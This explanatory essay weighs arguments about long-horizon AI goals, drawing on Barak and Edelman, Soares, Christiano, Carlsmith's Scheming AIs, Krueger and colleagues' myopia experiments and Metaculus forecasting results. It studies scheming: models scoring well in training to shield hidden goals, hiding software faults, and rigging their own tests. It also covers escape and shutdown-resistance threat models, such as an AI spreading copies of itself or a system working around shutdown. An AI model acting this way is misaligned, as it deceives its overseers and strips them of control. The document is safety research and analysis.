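Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They compare two ways AI could contribute to a firm's strategy.

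An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one, but a person decides. The adviser has to explain how its recommendation would improve something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation. The individual steps need not make measurable progress, and the firm benefits only if it follows the strategy for the long term. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has a good answer to every sequence of replies. The only full justification for the sacrifice is a tree of moves too large for anyone to read. The firm would likewise have to trust its AI system blindly.

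They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because surprises upset plans that depend on long chains of moves and countermoves. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust the system, since people can't agree on how well human executives perform. They can't rule out that an AI chief executive might instead have a superhuman intuition for good decisions, but they find no support for this in the successes of deep learning, the method behind most current AI.

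The comparison leaves out an AI executive that makes ordinary, explainable decisions using far more information than a person could absorb. One commenter guessed that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, could read about 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, nearly all of them summaries by other people. The commenter estimated that an AI could take in some thirty million times as much, including detailed records of every customer's behaviour. It might then notice opportunities that are missing from the summaries, without needing an elaborate plan. A human executive could get some of the same benefit from AI advisers that search the records, but the human contributes less as the advisers' analysis determines more of the decision.

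Barak replied to such doubts partly by arguing that people choose leaders largely for how well they believe the leaders' interests match their own. He thought an AI would therefore have to be vastly better than human candidates to be chosen. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered that an AI could well be that much better. She added that it could pose as a human or work through one, and that many people would volunteer to act for it if doing so brought them money and status.

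### How quickly foresight fades

Barak and Edelman's Claim 1 is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. Their main analogy is weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin over the next few days. Further ahead, their forecasts move back toward the seasonal average and the advantage shrinks. Barak and Edelman believe economic forecasting is much the same. They also cite advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to concentrate on those in between, where effort helps.

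A simple series shows how foresight can fade. Suppose a company's monthly sales, measured as a deviation from their average, keep 90% of the previous month's deviation and add a random shock. The deviation h months from now is

$$x_{t+h}=0.9^{h}x_t+\text{shocks that nobody can foresee}$$

The best possible forecast is 0.9ʰ times today's deviation, and it explains a fraction 0.81ʰ of the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knows the rule and today's value exactly, but not the future shocks. A weaker forecaster has a rough measurement that captures only half the variance in today's value.

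| Months ahead | Variance the perfect forecaster explains | Variance the weaker forecaster explains | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 41% | 41 |
| 5 | 35% | 17% | 17 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

At twenty months, even the best possible forecaster can predict almost none of the variation in sales, so a large advantage in skill makes little difference to accuracy, which supports Claim 1. But the size of the loss depends on how the forecaster uses the forecast. Suppose an investor bets a fixed stake on whether sales will be above or below average, and the payoff is proportional to the deviation. Her expected profit is proportional to 0.9ʰ, while the share of variance her forecast explains is the square of 0.9ʰ. At twenty months she still makes about 12% of what she would make if she knew the future, even though her forecast explains only 1.5% of the variance. If she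 can place many such bets, a weak forecast may earn her a lot.

The diminishing returns are even easier to see in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. If a forecaster's error doubles every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about twenty days.

Some commenters replied that a small lead in forecasting may be all an agent needs. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win a battle, and a trader who predicts prices slightly better can make a fortune. This is a good objection to the idea that small differences in accuracy don't matter, but the advantage in both examples comes from predicting the near future, which short-term AI can also do for people.

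### Resources that keep growing

Kosoy's main objection is that Barak and Edelman apply chaos theory to the wrong kind of system. Information about the present fades when a system keeps returning to the same range of states, as the sales series does. But economic output and technical knowledge have grown over long periods without settling into a fixed distribution. Kosoy accepts that physical limits will eventually stop this growth, but she thinks humanity is far enough from them that AI still has ample room to gain an advantage from long-term planning.

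The objection is stronger if we look at the effects of actions instead of the accuracy of forecasts. A system can have a lasting influence without predicting everything else that will happen. Suppose an agent adds 1 unit to the sales series today. After twenty months, only 0.12 of that unit remains. If the series kept all of its previous value each month, the whole unit would remain, and if it grew by 1% a month, the unit would become 1.22. In these last two cases, shocks make the total harder to forecast with each month ahead, but the agent still knows how much its own contribution will add.

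Barak replied that such a process has a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part may keep growing, but a relatively simple rule captures it best. The chaotic part is noise over the long run. A more sophisticated planner would therefore gain little from either. He added that complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, and mentioned theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no.

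Suppose a planner judges each of several conditions correctly 90% of the time, and each condition is as likely to hold as not. A rule that depends on one condition gives the right answer 90% of the time. A rule that depends on whether an even number of twenty conditions hold is right only 50.6% of the time, because each mistake reverses the answer. But a rule that follows the majority of twenty-one conditions is right about 80% of the time. So a plan can use a lot of information without being fragile. Plans are fragile when every step has to go as expected, as in the queen sacrifice.

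Kosoy was skeptical of the reply without a more rigorous version of it. She argued that processes run on many timescales at once, and that the state a fast process settles into affects the slower ones. A planner can start with the slow processes and work back to what it should do now. A government cannot forecast the weather on a particular day in thirty years, for instance, but it can plan a sea wall for the storms of that decade.

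Kosoy is right that long-range plans can work in a world full of unpredictable detail. But this alone doesn't give AI an advantage over people, because people already know they can build sea walls and reinvest their profits. To have an advantage, AI would need to find long-range opportunities that people miss even with the help of short-term AI.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also look for diminishing returns in human careers. If fast information processing were the key to leading companies and countries, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the average. They compare this prediction with Swedish data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017).

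Dal Bó and colleagues used the military's enlistment tests of men born between 1951 and 1980, about 90% of whom enlisted. Most took the tests at 18, and they had reason to try because the results affected their placements. The cognitive test covers problem solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and the military converts the results to a scale from 1 to 9. The middle 20% of men score a 5, and the top 4% score a 9.

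| Occupation | Horizon, as Barak and Edelman class it | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | Longer | 5.8 | 675 |
| Mayors | Longer | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | Longer | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | Longer | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | Longer | 6.7 | 1,926 |
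| Lawyers and judges | Shorter | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | Shorter | 6.8 | 513 |
| Economists | Shorter | 7.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | Shorter | 7.4 | 640 |

Dal Bó and colleagues put mayors 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84 above. Barak and Edelman estimate about 0.85 for the heads of large companies and 1.2 for doctors. The scale stops at 9, so someone two standard deviations above average gets the same score as someone three above. But if leaders came from the top 0.1%, their average would be 9, and even the heads of large companies average only 6.7.

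The same data contain evidence that cognitive ability helps leaders. Average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7. They also rise from unelected candidates to elected councillors, then to mayors and members of parliament. We would not expect such a regular pattern if ability made no difference to who leads. But the higher posts may simply attract abler people, and the scores don't measure how well anyone performs in the job.

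Several commenters argued that selecting on more than one trait can hide the value of intelligence. Suppose companies choose the top 1 in 1,000 people on overall suitability, which has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability. Those chosen will average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only 0.84 in cognitive ability. The second number is almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies. Each extra standard deviation of cognitive ability still adds a quarter of a standard deviation to expected suitability. If this relationship continued far beyond the human range, a candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability and average in everything else would be in the top 1% for suitability.

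The military's leadership score supports part of this explanation. Psychologists interview men who score at least 5 on the cognitive test, then rate their social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability. Dal Bó and colleagues find that mayors, members of parliament and chief executives have higher leadership scores than academics, although academics do better on the cognitive test. Luck and experience probably matter too. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* reports that the head of a large company often has more than a hundred subordinates who score higher on qualities associated with managers.

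Barak and Edelman's classification of jobs also has a problem. A reader of the essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If the reader is right, the table doesn't compare long-range work with short-range work.

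Edelman later conceded that the comparison with chief executives might be the weakest point in the essay, but added that even if greater intelligence improves an executive's performance, advanced short-term AI might fully substitute for it. Barak accepted that a mind far beyond the human range might be much better at strategy, but said there was no evidence for this and ample evidence that information processing helps with medium-term tasks. The Swedish data are therefore fair evidence against a simple link between intelligence and leadership among people, but very little evidence about minds outside the human range.

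### Winning with short plans

An AI may not need long-range foresight to gain power. One commenter argued that a superintelligent system with no advantage in complex long-term planning would make short plans that used its strengths. For example, it could break into computer networks and spread copies of itself before turning to harder projects. Such a system would combine a long objective horizon with a short lookahead.

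Uncertainty can even be a reason to gather power. Suppose ten futures are equally likely. Preparing for one of them yields 10 units if that future arrives and nothing otherwise, while saving money yields 3 units whatever happens. An agent that knows which future is coming will prepare for it and get 10 units, but one that doesn't know can expect only 1 unit from preparing, so it will save the money. Saving takes patience but hardly any prediction, so Claim 1 undermines elaborate strategies much more than the case for accumulating resources, including the argument from compounding.

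Edelman responded to a similar objection by asking why an AI without superhuman long-term planning would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with short-term AI, who can also accumulate resources. He thought the methods societies use against such people, including government oversight, coordination and the threat of retaliation, might also work against AI that is not much more capable than its human opponents. Barak said that a deceptive, power-seeking AI with only human-level planning would be one more actor of a kind the world already has.

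Barak expected hackers and defenders to keep competing as they do now, both using AI tools. He thought security work suited short-term systems because it has clear tasks, such as finding a flaw and supplying code that exploits it. Kosoy replied that defence is harder to specify. Software that has been proven secure may still be vulnerable if the hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes, and biological defences are even harder to verify.

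Barak and Edelman's replies work only if people have short-term systems that roughly match the hostile AI's short-term abilities. If a developer's newest model is months ahead of everyone else's, a plan that takes a few days could succeed before the others catch up. This would be a serious danger, but it would come from a lead in short-term abilities, which an ambitious person with sole access to the model could also exploit.

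### Chess with a human partner

Chess is a small historical test of whether people keep adding value as their software improves. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone in "advanced chess" tournaments. They know of no major such tournament since DeepMind released AlphaZero and engines became much stronger, and they presume the human player would now be superfluous. The lack of tournaments is only indirect evidence, since organisers may have had other reasons to stop holding them.

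These teams resembled the arrangement that Barak and Edelman expect to remain competitive, in which a person works alongside a system that calculates better. An observer in 2000 could have seen that human partners improved the results and wrongly concluded that they always would. Even if people with AI do better than AI alone today, that is weak evidence that they still will after the systems improve.

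Barak and Edelman would answer that chess is a poor model of business or politics. Its rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can return to the same position and try a different move. These differences are good reasons to expect human strategists to remain useful for longer in the wider world than they did in chess. But they amount to restating Claim 1, which still needs support from outside games.

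### Forecasting contests in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting contests offer some evidence from real events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments where developers enter bots that submit forecasts automatically. Ten experienced human forecasters, called Pro Forecasters or Pros, answer some of the same questions.

| Contest | Entrants | Questions | Questions Pros also answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
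| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 44 bots | 402 | 122 | Pros ahead, but not with statistical significance |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 54 bot-makers | 348 | 96 | Pros clearly ahead |
| Spring 2026 | 173 bots | 297 | 99 | Pros ahead, with the gap nearly closed |

The bots' progress has been uneven. In late 2024, the top bot's head-to-head score against the Pros on Metaculus was −8.9, up from −11.3 a quarter earlier, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) then reported a clear lead for the Pros over a team of the ten best bots. If the Pros had no advantage, a lead that large would appear by chance about once in 100,000 tries. The questions, the bots and the size of the bot team changed between contests, so the results don't form a clear trend.

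Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots had almost caught up by spring 2026. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws on several contests and other analyses, places bots above the general public, roughly level with active forecasters and below the best ones. *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026), an enthusiastic news item, reports that an AI forecaster called Mantic came fourth in the Metaculus Fall Cup, which ended in January 2026, and beat 99% of the human competitors. A single high finish may be partly due to luck.

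The published results don't separate forecasts by time horizon, and all the spring questions were short-range. They concerned events between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The regular contests are short by design, with a main tournament that repeats every four months and a smaller one that runs every two weeks (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

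These results are therefore little evidence for or against Claim 1, that the gap between strong and weak forecasters will shrink as forecasts reach further ahead. They do show that skill still helps over weeks and months. Wilson and Bash also found, in the contest for the first quarter of 2025, that models with better scores on general AI leaderboards tended to forecast better. But Barak and Edelman could accept this, since a few months may well fall within the range where effort helps.

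The contests are stronger evidence against the view that people will stay ahead because they understand business and politics in a way AI does not. The best human forecasters now have only a small lead over the best bots on questions like these. Forecasting is only part of strategy, though, because an executive also has to find good options and persuade people to carry them out. To test Claim 1 itself, researchers would need to compare the same forecasters on similar questions one month, one year and five years ahead. The five-year results for the bots that competed in spring 2026 would not be available until 2031.

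## Whether completing long tasks requires lasting goals

Developers want agents that can finish longer tasks, but the arguments about patience and power concern how far into the future an agent's goals extend. If no system can complete long tasks without acquiring lasting goals, developers will get agents with such goals even if they only want the tasks done. Otherwise, they could build agents that work on a project for months with no goal beyond delivering it.

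### Staying on course

AI systems in 2023 did poorly at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that these were more or less the same fact.

He argues that a long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody planned for, and that a system that switches to a new target after each one won't reach its original target. To succeed, it has to understand the obstacle, get around it and return to that original target. Suppose each step of a job has a 1% chance of an obstacle that would ruin the job. A system that can't recover finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. If it recovers from 99 obstacles in 100, it finishes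 the 1,000-step job 90% of the time.

Soares calls this steering "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which is close to what "goal-directed" means here. He makes no claim about feelings or about how the system works inside. He writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at long tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

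The argument is convincing about what happens during a task, but it doesn't show that the agent would keep pursuing its goal after the task ends. The bridge-designing agent would work around every setback, but only until the review. Longer tasks would then give agents goals that last as long as the task, so their objective horizons would be longer than a chatbot's but not open-ended.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may not steer toward the target its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. He expects a trained system to pursue a similar mix of things that went along with success in training. If people later tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle to those aims, and the system would be especially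 good at getting around obstacles.

Most of the danger depends on this second claim, which could be false even if the first is true. A reader who later reviewed the post added that a system, like a person, might want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, and might put integrity first when the two conflict.

### Planning for whatever goal the prompt names

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares had overstated the link. A model can be good at working out which action would produce the most of X without wanting X. He suggested testing this by asking the same model about Y. If it plans equally well for Y, it has a general skill at finding means to ends, and the end comes from the prompt, which people can change. Christiano pointed out that the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. He thought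 Soares's argument gained most of its force by switching between this sense of "want" and a weaker one, in which a system only plans well for the goal it is given.

Soares had answered a similar point in an earlier comment. A model can't produce a complete plan in advance, because the plan would have to cover every possible surprise. If a research project involves 20 experiments with three possible results each, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of results to prepare for. Something has to keep reasoning as the results come in, and he thought this reasoner was what people would need to make safe.

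But the reasoner can be a model that people consult 20 times, once after each experiment, and it doesn't need to have a goal for the project between consultations. One participant in the discussion imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person review each hour of its work and rate how well it seemed to serve the project. The AI might learn to produce work that reviewers like each hour, without having any goal for month six. The participant conceded that this might greatly reduce performance, and said it was unclear by how much.

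The disagreement is partly about what counts as the system. A language model that suggests the next step on request may have no lasting goal, but the program that repeatedly prompts it has one, stored in a file. Together they steer toward a distant outcome in Soares's sense, though people wrote the goal and can read or replace it.

Soares's defenders accepted most of this. They said he had claimed only that the ability to complete long tasks correlates with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden or uncontrollable, and that a goal taken from a prompt still counts. Both sides also agreed that an agent's goals might no longer be so easy to read if its ability came mainly from heavy reinforcement learning rather than from goals and procedures that people had written out. Rohin Shah expects developers to train agents this way.

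### What each view predicts

Christiano wanted Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it had wants. He suspected that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had made research ten times faster. A defender of Soares offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere: train a model only on text from before 1991 and see whether it comes up with certain later ideas about what superintelligent machines should do. That would test original thinking, but a model could pass without steering toward any outcome. Soares's first claim predicts little by itself because, as he says himself, it seems almost tautological that an agent that reliably completes long tasks steers toward outcomes.

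The two views differ about what causes lasting goals. Christiano expects a system that earns high reward in many settings to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. He thinks this tendency grows with general competence and has no special connection to long tasks. Suppose developers trained two equally competent systems, one on hour-long jobs and the other on month-long jobs. Soares's view implies that the second would pursue its targets more persistently, while Christiano's implies no particular difference.

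Another way to separate them would be to change an agent's assignment halfway through a long task. If the agent pursues the new goal as effectively as the old one, its goal comes from the prompt. If it keeps working toward the old goal, or toward something nobody assigned, that is evidence for lasting goals and perhaps for Soares's second claim. Drifting from the assignment without pursuing another goal would support neither side.

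### Training on short objectives

Barak and Edelman's Claims 4 to 6 concern training horizon. Claim 4 is that the learning signal may weaken exponentially as this horizon grows. If a system is rewarded only after a long series of actions, any of which might lead to a dead end, most attempts never reach a reward to learn from. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each action, 36% of attempts reach the reward when it takes 20 actions, 0.6% when it takes 100, and about one in 28,500 when it takes 200. Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero avoided much of this problem because chess, unlike the real world, offers few possible moves in each position and lets a program go back and try again.

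This problem is less serious the more skill the system already has. If earlier training reduces the risk of a dead end to 0.5% per action, 61% of 100-action attempts avoid one. Claim 4 is therefore a stronger argument about weak systems than about strong ones. Calendar time remains an obstacle for both. Carlsmith points out that a developer can't train a model to maximise annual profit by waiting a year for each reward, because there isn't enough time to repeat the process.

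Claim 5 is that some powerful systems will come from training on short objectives. Barak and Edelman's main example is next-token prediction, in which a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. They expect the model to have acquired most of its abilities before a company uses it for any long projects. They estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year, while training may cover a trillion. (They say this equals 5 million years of reading, but their own figures give 500,000.) The prediction objective is also slightly less short-term than it looks. *Scheming AIs* notes that, because of the standard design of language models, training also favors computations that help predict later tokens.

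According to Claim 6, a long-term goal can emerge consistently from short-term training only if pursuing it is connected with doing well on the short-term objective. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI software developer that earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests for a task. After deployment, it also writes the tests that will judge its future work. In their view, training taught the system to maximise the reward for each task separately, not the total over tasks it had influenced, so it would not deliberately write one faulty test and accept a low score on that task in order to collect easy rewards from then on.

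They give a parallel from GPT-3, an early large language model. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" about ten times, the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model that maximized its total prediction score over its own output could make a few bad predictions at the start and then fill the page with "blah", but GPT-3 didn't do this.

The parallel holds only if the software developer starts writing its own tests after training has ended. GPT-3 learned from text written by people, so nothing it wrote during that training could make its later predictions easier, and training could not have rewarded it for doing this. If the developer's actions affect the tasks it gets later in training, whether it learns to exploit this depends on the learning algorithm.

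### Experiments with short-sighted learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple learners. In each test, the learner could improve its later results by changing the situation it would face, an option that a properly myopic learner should have ignored.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes the next round easier to predict. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self, with a discount factor of 0 so that only the current reward should count. *Scheming AIs* describes a version in which the agent can take 1 unit each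 day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Taking the unit every day earns 100 units over 100 days, while giving every day earns 990. A learner that counts only today's reward should still take the unit, since it gains 1 whatever happened yesterday.

Krueger and colleagues found that plain learning algorithms did not exploit the opportunity in either test, as Barak and Edelman would expect. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward follows each action, sometimes learned to cooperate in the second test. They plotted results for five Q-learning agents, two of which cooperated almost 90% of the time.

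An agent that compares average rewards can produce this result without foresight. Suppose that 90% of the days on which it gives follow another day of giving. Its average reward for giving is then 9 units. If 80% of the days on which it takes follow a day of taking, its average reward for taking is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11, or 3 units. Taking would have earned 1 unit more on any given day, but the averages favour giving because they include the effects of the previous day's choice.

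Selection among learners had a stronger effect. In population-based training, several learners run in parallel, and the algorithm regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that have improved their own later circumstances score better at each comparison, so the procedure favours them even if each one learns myopically. Adding this selection step led to high failure rates on the tests. In a simulation of news recommendation, it also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

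As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from anything it set up. This worked in both simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation.

These experiments show that a designer can set the discount factor to 0 and still get behaviour that serves later rewards. They don't show that the learners acquired lasting goals. A Q-learning agent that cooperates stores one number for each of its two actions and doesn't plan ahead. Modern language models are far more complex, so results from 2020 on learners this small are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in them. Developers also select between models when they discard some and build on others, but according to *Scheming AIs*, this selection is probably weak compared with the direct pressure of training.

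### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krueger and colleagues' learners exploited an incentive present in their training. Christiano, replying to Barak and Edelman, described how a long-term goal could survive without any reward for pursuing it. Suppose a system has acquired some goal about the distant future and understands that training would change that goal if it scored poorly. It then has a reason to score well, whatever the goal is. Many long-term goals would therefore produce good behaviour in training, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would, essentially the goal of scoring well. Developers could not tell from the system's behaviour which kind of goal it had. Christiano did not expect this to happen early in training, and he called it a messy empirical question which goals training would produce.

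If Christiano is right, Claim 6 offers little protection. Barak and Edelman require a connection between the long-term goal and the short-term objective, and in Christiano's story the system creates that connection by deciding to score well. His argument suggests that some systems may acquire long-term goals, but it doesn't establish Hypothesis 2, which says that only systems with such goals will be powerful.

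The large number of suitable long-term goals is also weak evidence. Like the counts of reward functions that Thorstad criticised, it matters only if training could easily reach those goals. *Scheming AIs* gives two reasons to doubt this. A system that scores well for the sake of a distant goal has to spend some effort reasoning about how its score serves that goal, which may lower the score. Training also works by small adjustments that each have to improve the score, and a slightly longer horizon may not improve it. Carlsmith compares this to trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by making tiny changes to his brain. But he grants that intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable, as the evolution of the eye shows.

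Christiano also describes how developers could lengthen the training horizon without meaning to. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer according to how its software performs in the first hour of use. This rewards writing good software, but it also rewards hiding faults for an hour. When the company discovers hidden faults months later, it adds those cases to the training data as examples of what to avoid. The system may learn not to hide faults, or it may learn to hide only those that nobody will ever find, which requires looking much further ahead.

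The same process can change which systems survive. If 5% of candidate systems have long-term goals and never get caught, and each round of late checks removes 90% of the others, the long-term systems make up 34% of those remaining after one round and 84% after two. The assumption that they never get caught is weak. Another participant in the discussion objected that hiding every trace would be very hard even for a superhuman system, and that companies that found one would have good reason to react, since the faults would hurt their business.

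### Past the end of the episode

Long-term goals might also arise before a system understands anything about its training. *Scheming AIs* argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes for each maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, with no time limit. But training will penalise that goal whenever it lowers the model's reward, as it would if the model spent its five minutes writing a public letter calling on someone to solve the problem this century.

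Developers can test for goals that extend beyond a training episode. If they suspect that a model has learned to collect gold coins over all time instead of only during the episode, they can let it give up coins during the episode for more coins after it, and then penalise that choice. This method works best before the model can recognise that it is in training. After that, a model with the longer-term goal may take the coins now to keep training from changing that goal.

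Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as people do. It might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks, which could take a minute or a week. He thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely, because a limit on clicks doesn't reliably end by any particular date.

It is not obvious that longer episodes raise the risk. Suppose developers train a model on episodes that last a month. The main argument against goals beyond the episode still applies, since training exerts no direct pressure toward caring about the following year and penalises any sacrifice of this month's reward for it. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the risk rises at least somewhat. The model would get used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so training would have to change less for a long-term goal to guide its behaviour. He also has what he calls a very hazy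 intuition, which he can't justify, that a model trained to look a month ahead is more likely to start optimising over the indefinite future than one trained to look five minutes ahead. Even if the model cares only about its reward for the month, it has more time to seize control of that reward and benefit from doing so.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a somewhat better than human model that is coherently goal-directed, understands its situation and has had standard training on diverse, long, real-world tasks. A scheming model performs well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. The estimate is Carlsmith's personal judgment. He suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

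Some developers, however, will want models with long-term goals, and they may try to instil those goals through short training episodes. A company that wants a model to pursue profit over several years could reward each short piece of work according to how much a reviewer thinks it will contribute to that profit. Carlsmith sees two ways this could go wrong. The model may learn to impress the reviewer, which would leave it with a short objective horizon. Or it may acquire a long-term goal that differs from the intended one, because a reviewer who can't tell whether a plan will cause serious harm in three years can't reward the model for avoiding that harm.

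Even developers with no such ambitions want their systems to take account of some distant outcomes. Companies use short conversations to train chatbots to be harmless, but they want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't go off for ten years. A system that gave no weight to anything after the conversation would have no reason to refuse unless training had taught it a rule against giving that kind of help.

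## Whether short-horizon parts can match a long-horizon agent

A company that wants to be profitable in five years could combine AI systems that each answer one question or finish one small job, instead of using one system with a five-year objective. If people can get the same results this way, long-horizon agents lose their advantage, unless the combination is itself a long-horizon agent. In this section, "short-horizon" describes the objective horizon of a single component. The component's lookahead can still be long, because it may predict events years away even though its objective ends once it answers.

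### The modular company

Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning with several separate systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first system predicts will earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. None of these systems needs long-term earnings as its own objective. Carlsmith nevertheless counts the whole as an agentic planner with strategic awareness, which its designers would have built deliberately.

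The whole also fits the definition of a long-horizon agent used here. Suppose the generator offers three plans:

| Plan | Predicted earnings over ten years | Chance that the judges would approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | 99% |
| B | $90 million | 60% |
| C | $70 million | 97% |

If the rule is to adopt the highest-earning plan with at least a 95% chance of approval, the company chooses C. If a competitor then makes C impossible, the generator produces new plans and the company chooses again, so it keeps steering toward ten-year earnings. The ten-year objective comes from the question the first system answers and the rule for choosing a plan. If the owners ask about this quarter's earnings instead, the company's objective horizon shrinks, even though every component stays the same.

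Such a company could seek power even if none of its components values power. Plans to acquire money or computing capacity will score well whenever they raise predicted earnings. A plan that makes the company hard to shut down may also score well, and only the legal and ethical check can block it. The more plans the company searches, the more likely the check is to miss a bad one. If it misses one bad plan in 1,000, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1% among 10 bad plans and more than 99.99% among 10,000. The company will adopt such a plan if it also has the highest predicted earnings.

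An agent built from short-horizon parts still has the advantages of a long horizon. The main difference is that it's easier to control, because people can read the plans that pass between its parts, change the question or replace one part. A single trained agent may offer none of these options.

People can also fill some of the roles. If a manager chooses among the plans, the company pursues her objectives to the extent that she really decides. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check, but he adds that it may make no difference if the person's work doesn't meaningfully constrain the whole. For example, a manager who always approves the plan with the highest score doesn't change what the company does. If she instead rejects every plan she can't follow, she does change the company's behaviour, but she also loses any good plans among them. Human review also takes time. Reviewing 10,000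 decisions a day at one minute each would take about 21 people working eight-hour days, and Carlsmith expects such delays to create pressure for fuller automation.

### Drexler's services and Barak and Edelman's Claim 2

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to AI as a whole in 2019. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Developing new services would also be divided into bounded tasks. The collection could therefore keep gaining abilities without including an agent that pursues its own goals across all the services.

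Carlsmith finds some of this plausible. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need agentic planning, at least at current levels of performance, and specialised systems may need it less than general ones. He also thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. But he notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or "unbounded" agents. They apply less to an agent with one long but limited project, such as running a two-year drug trial. A delay at one hospital may change what every other hospital should do next, so some service has to plan for the whole trial.

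Chaining short steps together may not be enough to match a long-horizon agent. *Why Reasoning Fails To Plan* (2026) argues that language-model agents that reason step by step in effect choose whatever looks best at each step, which works over short horizons but fails when early actions have delayed consequences. The modular company's earnings predictor deals with this problem by scoring each plan on its distant results.

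Barak and Edelman's Claim 2 is that people may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from long-term systems. If so, people might be able to use certain abilities without the long-term goal, even if only long-horizon training could produce them. That would contradict Hypothesis 2, the claim that only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Barak and Edelman cite early research that identifies useful parts inside neural networks. They also note that components of AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, another chess engine, which by 2022 could beat programs trained in AlphaZero's way. But Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero rather than extracting a module, and both programs have objectives that end with the game.

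A module extracted from a long-horizon system might also retain some of that system's goal. Suppose engineers use the system's plan evaluator to advise people. If the evaluator learned to rate plans by how well they served the system's goal, people who follow its ratings will serve that goal too.

Barak and Edelman also argue that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. They give the example of quantum mechanics, which undergraduates now learn even though discovering it took several scientific revolutions. A complex system might likewise be able to explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker.

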